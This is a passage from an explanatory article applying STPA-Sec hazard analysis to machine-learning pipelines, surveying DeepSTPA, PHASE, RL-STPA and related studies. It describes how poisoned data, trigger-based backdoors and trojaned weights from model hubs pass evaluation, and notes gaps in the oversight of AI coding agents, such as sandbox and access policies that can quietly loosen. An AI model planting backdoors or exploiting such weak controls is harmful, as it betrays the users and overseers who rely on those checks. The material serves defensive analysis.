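# STPA-Sec of the machine-learning development pipeline: how attacks on data, labels, weights and tools become operational losses

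## How STPA-Sec describes a machine-learning pipeline

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a method for finding how deliberate interference can lead a system to an outcome its stakeholders will not accept. It extends STPA, a hazard analysis method from safety engineering that looks for inadequate control as well as broken parts. Young and Leveson (2013) proposed STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security* as a way for security staff, operators and domain experts to analyse a system together, from the top down. Analysts have since applied it to systems including autonomous vehicles and medical devices.

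A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of work that produces a model. People and programs collect data, label it, train a model on it, test the result, place the approved version in a registry (an organisation's store of approved model versions) and release it into a product. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model behaves. Someone who can alter the data, labels, weights or tools can therefore change a product's behaviour without direct access to it. The harm may occur months later and in another organisation, which makes the pipeline hard to analyse with methods that start from an intruder and a network to guard.

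### Control and failure

Older hazard analysis techniques divide a system into components, examine how each might fail and combine the results. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that many modern accidents involve no failed component. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose parts all did what their designers specified. Engineers knew that sensors on its landing legs would give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software mistook the signals for touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

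STPA is based on an accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), that treats such cases as problems of control. A controller is a person, team or program that acts on a process by issuing control actions. It selects those actions using feedback and a process model, which consists of what a person or team believes about the process, or the values a program stores about it. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the thermostat as the simplest example. Its process model holds the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a rule for how heating moves the temperature towards the setpoint. If the sensor reads too low, the thermostat can heat a room that is already warm, even though the thermostat itself is working correctly.

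Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and more. They also develop and teach the method, so the claim deserves some caution. The argument for using STPA on a pipeline rests instead on the fact that a model can learn from corrupted data without any part being broken.

### The four steps

Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders name the losses, which can include deaths, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. The analysts then name the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions and that designers have some power over. The handbook gives the example of a nuclear plant. Whether people die depends partly on the wind, but the engineers can only prevent the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In a pipeline, "a model in use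 carries behaviour that an outsider can switch on" can be a hazard (H-1 below), but "a stranger publishes a poisoned file" cannot, because designers have no power over it. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a security constraint, a condition that the system must enforce. For H-1, the constraint is that no model in use may carry behaviour that an outsider can switch on.

The next part is the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, their control actions and the feedback they receive. Commands run downward and feedback runs upward. The diagram can also include inputs and outputs that are neither control actions nor feedback, which matter a great deal in machine learning because most of what flows through the pipeline is data. An arrow shows that a channel exists, but not that commands are obeyed or that feedback is true.

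In the third step the analysts take each control action in turn and look for the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. The result is a list of unsafe control actions, or UCAs, of four kinds. The handbook illustrates them with aircraft brakes; the pipeline examples here are applications of its definitions:

- **A controller does not provide a needed action.** The data team leaves a source in the dataset after learning that a stranger has taken it over.
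- **A controller provides an action that leads to a hazard.** An engineer starts a training run with a software package that an attacker has altered.
- **The action comes too early, too late or out of order.** The deployment lead releases a model before the evaluation team has reported.
- **A continuous action stops too soon or lasts too long.** A crawler goes on fetching pages from a domain after its owner has let the registration lapse.

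Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete, with subdivisions for actions that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. A particular list of UCAs may still be incomplete, because an analyst can fail to think of a context. They also insist that a safeguard elsewhere in the system is no reason to remove a UCA, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail. Every entry above would therefore stay on the list even with a file scanner in front of the registry.

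The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action occurs, or why a safe one does not take effect, and how a hazard follows. An unsafe control action may occur because the controller has broken down, its decision rule is poor, another controller gave it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong because feedback was false, late, misread or absent. A safe control action may not take effect because the command is lost or changed on its way, or because the process does not respond as it should.

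Writing scenarios is the least mechanical part of the method. The handbook warns against writing single causes ("sensor failure", "loss of power") where a scenario should connect several. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), by one of the handbook's two authors, sets out a formal structure for scenarios, comparable to the fixed form of a UCA. The structure is meant to help new practitioners, who get stuck at this step, and to help reviewers find gaps.

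### What the security version adds

STPA-Sec adds very little to the STPA procedure. The losses, control structure and unsafe control actions (UCAs) stay as they are in a safety analysis. In the fourth step, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the decision rule, whether one could inject, spoof, alter, intercept or read the feedback or the command, and whether one could act on the process directly.

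In the handbook's aircraft example, an automatic brake controller does not brake on landing because its process model wrongly shows the aircraft as still in the air. The controller may have received a low wheel speed because the wheels were hydroplaning on a wet runway, or because an attacker spoofed the signal. Either cause leads to the same error in the process model and the same missing brake command, so a design that checks touchdown by some independent means may deal with both.

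STPA-Sec changes the starting point of the analysis more than the procedure. Young and Leveson focus on the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state, rather than on the threat that exploited that state and was the immediate cause of the loss. Leveson (2020) goes further and proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. She argues that it follows from this definition that security work should look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. Starting from losses is attractive in practice because an organisation can write down its unacceptable losses on one page, while the list of possible attackers and techniques is long and keeps changing.

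STPA-Sec ranks findings by the losses they could lead to, but it does not estimate how likely an attack is or what resources it would require, so a team with a small budget needs some other way to choose among its scenarios. The fourth step also requires imagination, which the method does not supply. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a test of this at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A defending team used STPA-Sec on a swarm of surveillance drones that guards a base, and an attacking team with incomplete knowledge of the design used a modified form of the method to plan attacks.

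The two teams identified the same losses and nearly the same hazards. But the defenders had not anticipated 11 of the attackers' 21 scenarios, and 10 would have succeeded at least in part. In one, the attackers create something ambiguous far from the real intrusion, because the drones leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, though in this one exercise it seems to have helped with only about half of them.

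### Development and operation

Almost all of these examples concern a system in operation. A machine-learning pipeline belongs to development, which *Engineering a Safer World* also covers. Leveson draws a control structure for development beside one for operation. In the development structure, company management sets policy and standards, projects adapt them, and designers pass constraints to the people who build and check the components. Test reports and hazard analyses go back up the hierarchy. The operation structure has similar layers of control, with the running process at the bottom.

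The development and operations structures are linked. When development ends, the hazard analyses and the reasons behind the design should go to the people who will maintain the system. Operating procedures and audits should be based on the constraints that guided the designers. In a machine-learning pipeline, the weights also pass from development to operations. Users and operators see behaviour that no test produced, and they should report it to the developers.

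Process models also matter in development. Developers hold beliefs about the product and about their own process, such as who checks what. *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates this with the loss of a Milstar satellite and the Titan/Centaur system carrying it into orbit. There was a typing error in the load tape, a data file the flight computer used to work out its steering instructions. No group of developers was testing the software with the real tape, though each thought another group was.

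This case was an accident, but most of what follows has the same pattern. A data file made during development became part of the process model of a controller in operation. The error could go undetected because people were wrong about what the others were checking. Model weights play the same role as a load tape, but they contain billions of numbers that nobody can proofread.

The two structures can also diverge over time. Leveson uses the term asynchronous evolution when parts of a control structure change at different rates. In 1994, for example, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq; the fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The same kind of mismatch arises in a pipeline when engineers begin to build on downloaded weights while the registry's checks are still designed only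 for models that originated in-house.

Recent STPA-Sec work on machine learning mostly covers systems in operation. Walsh and colleagues name poisoned training data as one of the attack surfaces that set AI apart from ordinary software. But their control diagram runs from the human operator through a software agent to the drones and sensors, with the vision model already trained, and none of the attacks they list affects its training. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates STPA-Sec for medical devices with a machine-learning component. The tool treats every connected part, from glucose meter to phone, as a place where an attacker could feed in false data, but only while the trained model is in use. Two methods from safety engineering, DeepSTPA and PHASE, include the model's development in the analysis.

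### The pipeline as a control structure

The table applies the handbook's elements to a generic pipeline. It is not a published analysis, and a real organisation would divide the roles differently.

| Stage | Controller | Controlled process | Control action | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data team, with its crawler and filters | The stored dataset | Admit or remove a source or item | Filter reports, staff notes on samples | Who controls each source; whether the stored copy matches the reviewed one |
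| Labelling | Annotators, under a labelling lead | The label records | Assign a label; accept or reject a batch | Agreement between annotators, audits against known answers | What the item shows; whether annotators work independently and in good faith |
| Training | Training engineer, with the build server | The model's weights | Choose data, starting weights and packages; start or stop a run | Logs, error curves, file checksums | Where the starting weights and packages came from; what the run has changed |
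| Evaluation | Evaluation team | Tests of a candidate model | Choose tests; pass or fail the candidate | Scores, reports from people trying to break the model | Whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters in use |
| Registry | Release manager | The set of approved versions | Promote or revoke a version | Evaluation verdict, provenance record, signatures | Where the version came from; whether it is the one that passed |
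| Release | Deployment lead | The model in the product | Deploy, roll back or withdraw | Monitoring, user complaints, incident reports | Which version is running; how it behaves outside the tests |

In the registry row, provenance means a verifiable record of where an artefact came from and how it was built. The rows connect through their outputs. A dataset passes from the first row to the third, and weights pass from the third to the fourth. At each handover, the receiving controller needs a belief about work it did not see. Much of the last column amounts to the assumption that somebody upstream has checked that work, an assumption the Milstar developers also made.

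Some entries could be placed elsewhere in the table. The build server, which runs training jobs automatically, is itself a controller under the engineer, and a detailed analysis would give it a separate row. The handbook recommends starting with a coarse diagram and adding such detail later.

### Poisoning, backdoors and trojaned weights

Poisoning means corrupting training data or labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on its examples, and nothing in that procedure distinguishes planted examples from genuine ones. An attacker may want to cause general damage, such as making a filter miss more spam. The more troubling aim is to make the model give one wrong answer on one subject while leaving everything else intact. In the table, poisoned items enter through data collection or labelling, and the attacker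 needs no access to the organisation's computers if the organisation gathers its data from sources that anyone can write to.

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a rare phrase in a text or a small sticker in a photograph. Without it the model performs normally, so it passes tests written by people who do not know the trigger. The evaluation team then receives accurate but misleading scores. The handbook describes a closely parallel case, in which a wheel sensor correctly reports zero speed because the wheels have locked, but the aircraft is still sliding. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who controls the training run or can edit the weights directly does not need it.

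Trojaned weights are model parameters that contain a backdoor. One organisation can publish them in a file and another can download it, often from a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Developers commonly train published weights further on their own data instead of starting from scratch, and a backdoor may remain in the retrained model. A model file that carries malicious code is a separate danger. Some file formats allow code to run when a computer opens the file, and that code can attack the computer whatever the weights contain. Trojaned weights run none of the attacker's code, so they can arrive in a file that a malware scanner would correctly pass.

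### Where the attack belongs in the diagram

Under Leveson and Thomas's definitions, a training example is fairly clearly neither a command nor feedback. For them, control involves purposeful decisions towards a goal, usually with authority and supervision. A training example changes the weights, but the power to influence something is not enough, and a web page has no authority over the model that somebody trains on it. The example also carries information about the world to a program, but feedback gives a controller information about the process it controls, and a page written years before the training run contains no information about that run.

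A training example is an input, a flow that is neither control nor feedback. The decision to admit it to the dataset is a control action. A report about the example, such as a reviewer's note on a sample of the dataset, is feedback.

Labels have two roles. When an annotator assigns a label, that is a control action on the label records, and the stored label is then an input to training. Machine-learning engineers also speak of "human feedback" when annotators rank a model's answers for use in later training. In STPA's vocabulary, the stored rankings are inputs too, and they count as feedback only when someone reads them to judge how the model is doing. An analyst who draws a control action as feedback will overlook it in the third step but will still reach the same scenarios in the fourth, when asking what happens if that feedback is missing or late.

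An analyst could draw the attacker as a controller, since someone who poisons a web page has a goal and makes purposeful decisions, but this would produce constraints that nobody in the organisation can enforce. Analysts invert each UCA into a constraint on the controller's behaviour, so the attacker's UCA would become "The attacker must not publish poisoned pages". With the data team as the controller, the constraint could instead be "The data team must not admit pages from a source that has changed hands since review", which the team can act on.

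The diagram has no box for an outside attacker. The analysis assigns the unsafe control action (UCA) to the legitimate controller that admits or uses the corrupted item. The attack appears in the loss scenario, where it explains why that controller's belief was false or why its command was not carried out as intended. This puts the constraint where it can be enforced, but does not settle who was at fault.

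Because the diagram conventionally leaves out attackers, it cannot show how they watch defences and adapt. To address this, the attacking team in Walsh and colleagues' exercise did a separate analysis from its own side, choosing the losses it wanted to cause and working back to the unsafe actions that would cause them. A defender can do the same as a check without redrawing the main diagram.

An insider, or an outsider who has taken over an insider's tools, is an exception. A bribed annotator already has a box in the labelling row, and so does a hijacked build server. The controller itself is hostile in these cases, and the UCA belongs to it. The useful questions are about the controller one level up: why the labelling lead accepted the batch or the engineer trusted the server's output, and what feedback would have shown that something was wrong. The usual question of what the hostile controller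 wrongly believed doesn't help, because the annotator may know the right label and enter another, and the server may be running a decision rule that the attacker wrote.

### One unsafe control action in full

*The release manager promotes a checkpoint to the registry when its base weights have no verified origin.* [H-1]

A checkpoint is a model's state saved during or after training, and the base weights are the weights that training started from. Leveson and Thomas build every UCA from the same five parts. In this one, the source is the release manager, the type is "provides", the control action is promotion to the registry, and the context is everything after "when". The tag in brackets links the UCA to its hazard, which is a model with behaviour that an outsider can switch on.

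The context in a UCA must state a fact about the world. The handbook's rules exclude "when the manager wrongly thinks that the weights are safe", because a false belief is a cause of the UCA and belongs in the fourth step. The context "when its base weights contain a backdoor" would be valid and closer to the harm, but the release manager may have no test for a backdoor, whereas the lack of a verified origin is visible at the moment of decision. A full analysis would include UCAs for both the backdoor and the unverified origin. Inverting the UCA above gives the constraint that the manager must not promote a checkpoint unless someone has verified the origin of its base weights. This constraint is enforceable but limited, because a reputable supplier can unknowingly train on poisoned data and then publish properly signed weights.

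The loss scenarios then differ in their causes. In one, an attacker publishes trojaned weights on a model hub under a name that resembles a well-known laboratory's. The training engineer downloads them, the evaluation scores look good, and the release manager takes the name as proof of who published them. The manager's process model is wrong, and the missing feedback is a signature that the manager could check. In another, the manager knows that the origin is uncertain but promotes the checkpoint anyway because the written procedure requires only a passing score. The fault is in the decision rule, and the attacker merely benefits from it. An attacker with access to internal records could also forge the provenance entry, and the manager would then follow a sound procedure using false information. In all three scenarios, the hazard arises only once the model is in use, and the loss occurs later,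 for instance when a vehicle's vision model misreads a road sign.

An attack can also succeed without this UCA. Suppose the release manager promotes a checkpoint with a sound and verified history, and an attacker with stolen credentials then replaces the file in the registry. The manager's command was safe but did not take effect as intended, which is the handbook's second kind of scenario. The unsafe action is one row further down, where a deployment lead puts the stored file into service without comparing it with the one that passed the tests.

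## Safety analyses that include the development process

Most analysts who apply STPA to machine learning study a finished model in use and leave out the work that produced it. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, searched titles and abstracts for STPA together with machine learning, robotics or autonomous systems and found 144 papers. They kept the 31 that actually combined the two subjects, published between 2015 and 2023. According to their summary table, only two of the 31 model the development process as well as operation. Both concern autonomous vehicles and cover security as well as safety. Only five of the 31 cover security at all, so security analysts may have been more willing to look at development, but the numbers are too small to say.

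Qi and colleagues argue that information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the cause in conventional equipment. But when a learned model fails, the cause may lie in the training data, the training run or the network design, and someone watching the product in use cannot see any of these.

Three analyses include development in the diagram. Qi and colleagues propose one, DeepSTPA, in the same paper as their survey. The others are PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety, and a 2026 study of AI coding agents inside the companies that build them. Between them, the three were meant mainly to find developers' mistakes, harm to patients, artists and the public, and ways a company could lose control of its own AI systems, rather than attacks.

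*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. A reward function scores the agent's actions, and the agent gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total score. The hazard analysis begins with an already trained agent, so RL-STPA is not a fourth method that includes the development process. It replaces the control structure with the phases of a mission and tests the agent in each phase under disturbances. In the paper's example, a simulated drone delivering packages in a forest got past a tree in every run without wind, in 95% of runs with a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55% at 9 metres per second.

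RL-STPA uses training only as a remedy. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they do not report how the retrained drone performed. Their analysis does not include the developer as a controller, so they do not examine when a developer might choose an unsafe reward function. Tests of this kind would also be a poor way to find a backdoor, because a drone that swerves at the sight of a painted marker would pass every wind test in which the marker did not appear.

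### From a reward function to a collision

In DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues extend the ordinary STPA diagram to include the stages of a model's life (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment). They also draw the layers of the model's neural network as separate elements.

The worked example is an automatic emergency brake for a car, controlled by a deep Q network. The network estimates the total future reward of each available action, known as its Q value, and the system normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The losses are damage to the car, damage to things around it and human injury. Because the agent learns in a simulation, the developer prepares the environment instead of data, by writing the reward function and designing the simulated traffic scenarios.

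UCA-1 in Qi and colleagues' list is "Incomplete reward function design", which they explain as a developer neglecting a secondary goal that the agent should also fulfil. Suppose the reward function penalises hard braking and collisions with cars, but not collisions with cyclists. During training, the agent loses points whenever it brakes hard for a cyclist and gains nothing by it. The evaluation team will catch the omission if its tests include cyclists, but if it scores the agent with the same reward function, the agent will do well. In the finished car, the network then assigns a higher Q value to continuing than to braking, and the car hits a cyclist.

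An analyst who studied only the car would find the last part of this chain, where the braking component does not provide the correct signal (UCA-3 in Qi and colleagues' list). DeepSTPA lets the analyst trace the chain back from there to the developer.

UCA-2 is a wrong choice of hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. One of these sets how often the agent tries an action other than the one it currently rates best. Qi and colleagues do not trace this UCA to a crash, but the causes they give for another entry make it possible to do so. If the agent explores too little, it may never discover that braking earlier avoids a collision. Its estimate of the value of early braking then stays wrong (UCA-5), and the car brakes too late.

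The case shows that a hazard on the road can begin with a development decision, but the analysis covers such decisions in little detail. "Incomplete reward function design" does not specify a controller, context or hazard. In the handbook's form it might read: "The developer provides a reward function with no penalty for hitting cyclists when the car will drive on roads that cyclists use." UCA-5 is a numerical error inside the network, not anyone's decision, so it belongs among the causes in the fourth step.

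Qi and colleagues also write loss scenarios only for UCA-5. They attribute both of the developer's UCAs to human error. A security analyst needs to go further, because an attacker may have caused the developer's false belief. The developer may have copied the reward function from a public code repository that someone had altered, or relied on a colleague's review that never took place.

Qi and colleagues' claim that the original STPA cannot identify UCA-1 is too strong. Leveson had drawn a control structure for development years before, and nothing in the handbook prevents an analyst from including the reward function's author. The earlier braking study that they use as their baseline left the author out.

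### What "perturbed" could mean

A developer who trains an agent always provides some reward function, so it is more useful to examine what is wrong with the function than whether one was provided. The handbook's subdivisions (too strong, too weak, in the wrong direction) suit a physical control such as a brake pedal better than a file of code or data. Qi and colleagues therefore add four terms for actions that a controller does provide: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed.

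"Wrong" and "incomplete" appear in the developer's UCAs above. An invalid reward function might return values outside the range the training code accepts. "Perturbed" appears in none of the five worked UCAs. Machine-learning researchers use the word for small changes to data, whether they come from a noisy sensor or from someone trying to fool the model. An analyst can use it to record that an item differs from what it should have been without specifying who or what changed it.

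That openness would let an analyst include an attacker, although Qi and colleagues do not use it for that purpose. Suppose a developer takes traffic scenarios from a shared library, and an intruder has edited the library so that vehicles with a certain sticker never cause a crash. An agent trained on these scenarios may learn that it need not brake for the sticker. The UCA would be "The developer provides perturbed traffic scenarios when training a braking agent." The loss scenario would include the intruder and explain why the developer thought the library was sound. Comparing the files with a protected reference copy would reveal the change, whether an intruder or a disk fault had caused it.

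The word "perturbed" can also blame the wrong controller. If an intruder edits a sound reward function before the training run, the developer has done nothing unsafe. The UCA belongs to the engineer or build server that later starts the run without comparing the file with the approved version, as with the file swapped in the registry. Before using the word, an analyst needs to establish whether the change came before or after the controller acted.

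### Boundaries around processes

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked whether AI systems are so unusual that STPA would need major changes. They decided that it needed only a few adaptations, which they wrote up as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The guideline grew out of three case studies:

- **An early warning for sepsis.** A Dutch hospital is developing a linear regression model to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous condition in premature babies, before doctors suspect it.
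- **Automatic insulin doses.** Researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning agent that would set doses for people with diabetes.
- **Images for storyboards.** Film-makers use text-to-image models to sketch scenes for a client.

Rismani and colleagues chose three system boundaries for each case and drew a control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in all. Five cover development, from collecting data to combining a model with its safety filters, and four cover use.

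The boundary of an analysis should enclose something that designers can control. Developers choose the training data, the architecture and the tests, but not what the model learns, which they may not understand. Rismani and colleagues therefore found it hard to draw a boundary around the model and instead drew it around processes, such as the preparation of a training set. DeepSTPA, by contrast, examines the network layer by layer. Processes are the better choice for most questions about attacks on a pipeline, because a company can enforce a rule about who may edit a dataset but can hardly enforce one about what a layer has learned.

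In the sepsis case, including the development process in the analysis reveals a UCA in which the data-processing team selects clinical variables that indicate whether a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model could then learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. It might score well on past records, since they contain the same clue, but on the ward it would tend to raise the alarm only once a doctor was already worried, too late for an early warning. Its good scores would be as misleading as a backdoored model's, even though nobody attacked the pipeline.

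The project also had a weakness that is hard to see in its diagram, which shows a data collection team and a data-processing team in separate boxes. Rismani and colleagues note that the two teams were the same people. Someone reading the diagram could assume that the second team would notice the first team's mistakes, but both teams held the same beliefs. In a pipeline under attack, a single stolen account could likewise be used both to add a source and to approve it.

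Missing feedback between teams was a cause of trouble in all three cases. Developers often train a model on a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier, with no channel between the two groups afterwards. The case studies do not cover attacks, but the same gap could leave compromised data in use after an attack is discovered. For example, the makers of a dataset might discover in March that a stranger has taken over one of its sources, and remove the affected images. A company that downloaded the dataset in January would keep training on the old copy because nobody there had heard about the change. A constraint could require the makers to record who has each version and to notify those users when an item is withdrawn.

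Delay has a similar effect inside a company. In the text-to-image case, a responsible-AI team sets requirements for the training data, and a product team designs the filters that enforce them. In one scenario, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to finish on time, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters and harmful content stays in the dataset. An attacker could exploit this without access to the filters by using a kind of poisoned item that the older filters miss.

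Some developers retrain their models on data that arrives during use, so the models keep changing and any such analysis is harder to keep current. The PHASE guideline gives the example of a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in which a filter removes unusual people from the training data as outliers. If the filter keeps removing them while the system is in use, the developers end up with a low-quality dataset. Each new version of the model would then learn from a population that the filter had already made more uniform.

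Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to update their work when a product changes, especially when its control diagram changes. When retraining changes a model's behaviour but not the diagram, they suggest recording the change in the existing elements, such as a controller's process model or the feedback that developers receive from evaluation. In a security analysis, the analyst can check the release manager's belief that last month's approval still applies to the model now running. Retraining on user data also gives outsiders a new chance to influence the model with every cycle, which none of the three case studies examines.

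### Rules without a named author

DeepSTPA and PHASE mostly deal with the people who build a model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks at the higher level, where someone decides what those people and their tools may do. It considers a generic company that uses its own AI models as coding agents. The agents can change the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially the pipelines that train and test later models, so development in such a company is also a system in operation.

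The findings about governance come from STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA for systems that exist mainly as written descriptions. An analyst takes a description of how a system should work and looks for incomplete control loops, responsibilities that nobody holds and poor coordination between controllers. AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from published safety frameworks, documents released with models, and legislation.

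The resulting description names four controllers that enforce rules:

- access control, which decides who may reach which resources;
- a list of commands that agents may run;
- automated tests that flag changes to security-relevant properties of the code;
- sandboxes, which restrict what a running program can touch.

It does not specify who writes the policy that each of the four enforces. Each could therefore work perfectly while its policy gradually loosened. Code review offers little protection against this, because reviewers judge one change at a time and may accept a long series of small exceptions that they would have refused as a single request.

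The public documents also mention four control actions without naming anyone to carry them out: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter, pausing or restricting activity, and reporting incidents. They name one controller who can widen a model's deployment but none who can narrow it.

Carlucci and colleagues caution that these are gaps in the public record. A company may well have an owner for every policy and see no reason to publish the name. They consider the gaps more serious for risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law now requires these documents and outsiders should be able to check that someone prepares them.

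Leaving out the policy author also matters for attacks, though the study did not set out to examine them. If an intruder persuades somebody to add a malicious package to the approved list, the build server installs it exactly as its rules require, and the intruder never has to defeat a control. The UCA belongs to the person who approved the new entry, but a diagram that starts at the build server has no box for that person. The generic pipeline table has the same gap, because its top level is the teams doing the work.

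### Time, cost and disagreement

Few authors report how long an analysis of development takes. In the text-to-image case, Rismani and colleagues report in the supplement to the current version of their paper that their lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA within one of the three boundaries. This figure covers one analyst experienced in the method, and apparently excludes the eight interviews and the workshop with 15 participants that supplied the information. In the insulin case, the lead author and two specialists met regularly from February to August 2023 to work on two analyses.

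If each stage of a six-stage pipeline took as long as that one scope, a first pass would need 60 to 72 hours, plus the time to find out how each stage works. Much of the effort goes into listing UCAs and loss scenarios. Rismani and colleagues report between 9 and 22 UCAs per scope for seven of their nine scopes. The PHASE guideline suggests that an analyst can easily find two to five loss scenarios per UCA, so the longest list alone could produce 44 to 110. A large company can manage this, but it would be a considerable burden for a small team that retrains its model every month. To keep the first round small, the guideline recommends three or four controllers and controlled processes, with four or five control actions. Qi and colleagues give no hours for DeepSTPA but rate its cost and difficulty as high, compared with low for ordinary STPA.

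Two competent teams may reach different results. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose advantage is that they record each judgement for others to inspect. Rismani and colleagues also say that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the outcome, and call for industry standards for what makes a good analysis.

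The control diagram for the sepsis alarm depends on whether doctors must act on it. If they must, the warning system is a controller above them; if they may ignore it, the alarm is feedback to them. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions, one with three main control actions and the other with two. A hospital can check its own policy to decide which applies, but the answer may be less clear in a machine-learning pipeline. One analyst might treat a model hub as an outside supplier and place every constraint on the company that downloads from it, while another might draw the hub as a controller with its own duty to check uploads. Both diagrams are defensible, but only the second would prompt an analyst to ask what the hub's staff knew.

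None of the three studies had separate teams analyse the same system, so they don't show how much results vary between teams. A company that relies on one analyst's list should at least ask a colleague to draw the control structure independently before the third step begins, because all the later steps depend on that structure.

### Whether a larger diagram finds what matters

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA and the earlier braking study qualitatively on six attributes. They judge that STPA identifies hazards and their causes "partially" and that DeepSTPA does so "comprehensively". They call the result unsurprising, since DeepSTPA models more control actions and therefore yields more UCAs, scenarios and requirements.

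A count of UCAs cannot show that DeepSTPA finds the important ones. A larger diagram produces more UCAs whether or not the additions are useful. Some of DeepSTPA's extra UCAs also describe the same failure at different points in the causal chain. For example, the wrong Q value in UCA-5 is one reason for the missing brake signal in UCA-3.

A fair test would compare the list with something the analysts did not write. They could analyse a pipeline without knowing its history and then check whether their list included the failures that had occurred, or they could face a separate attacking team, as in the exercise by Walsh and colleagues. None of the three studies includes such a test. Applying the method to a known incident provides weaker evidence because the analyst already knows where the failure was.

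The objection refutes the claim to be comprehensive, but there is still a good reason to include development. Suppose the emergency brake contains a backdoor and does not respond to a car with a particular sticker. An analyst who examines only the finished car can find the UCA (the system does not brake when an obstacle is ahead) and list a faulty decision rule among its causes. The analyst can also propose an independent radar that applies the brakes whatever the network decides, which is perhaps the most valuable constraint for cars already on the road. But the analyst cannot make anyone responsible for keeping the backdoor out of the next model, because the diagram omits the people who chose the traffic scenarios and started the training run.

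An additional entry is worth having if it leads to a constraint on an identifiable controller that the existing entries do not supply. UCA-1 qualifies once it is rewritten in full, because it then specifies what the developer must include in the reward function. DeepSTPA's UCA-4, in which a layer of the network scans images too coarsely, does not qualify, because rewording it as a decision by the developer makes it another wrong setting, which UCA-2 already covers. The late requirements in the text-to-image case qualify easily, because they lead to a deadline for the responsible-AI team and a rule that the product team may not start filtering until it has an answer.

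## Security analyses of machine-learning systems

Few analysts have applied STPA-Sec to machine learning itself, rather than to a product that contains a trained model, such as a drone or medical device. Parada's MIT thesis, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System* (2023), applies it to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as labelled photographs. According to the abstract, Parada chose the method because these models are opaque. A model may have billions of parameters, and its individual outputs are hard to explain, so Parada studies how the parts of the whole system interact. His recommendations are not tied to a particular product.

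The thesis followed earlier work at MIT's business school. In *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021) suggested a STAMP-based study as future work. Their picture of a machine-learning system comes from *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications* (Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson, 2020). *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications* simplified a nine-part diagram from *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020).

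In the simplified version, a learning algorithm sets the model's parameters using training data, and developers check the result against validation data. Once the model is in use, an inference process turns its output into a recommendation or an action, and some of these results become new training data. One example is a diagnostic system that suggests likely illnesses and learns from the suggestion the doctor accepts.

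Shukla and colleagues call this return path a feedback loop, though in STPA's terms the accepted diagnoses are an input. The MIT papers do not list UCAs, but one for this example might read: "The data team adds accepted diagnoses to the training set when no later test has confirmed them." An attacker with a doctor's stolen password could accept the wrong diagnosis for one unusual combination of symptoms, and the next version of the model might learn the error. The data team believes a doctor's acceptance means the diagnosis was right, and it gets no feedback about what later happened to the patient.

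Developers often create validation data by holding back part of the training data, which makes it a poor check against poisoning. If an attacker plants 500 mislabelled images in a collection of 50,000 and the developers hold back a random fifth, about 100 of the planted images end up among the 10,000 validation images, where the wrong label counts as correct. A model that has learned the attacker's rule can then score up to one percentage point higher than one that has not.

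The same thing can happen without an attacker. The 2021 paper mentions a skin cancer detector that treated ruler markings as a sign of melanoma, because most of its pictures of malignant lesions included a ruler. Held-back pictures from the same collection would have contained the rulers too. A useful constraint is that the evaluation team must also test on data from a source the data team did not supply.

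### What developers believe about borrowed parts

For the 2021 paper, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 15 organisations, including nine managers, four developers and four security specialists. They did not use STPA-Sec, but many of the answers describe, in STPA-Sec terms, process models and missing feedback.

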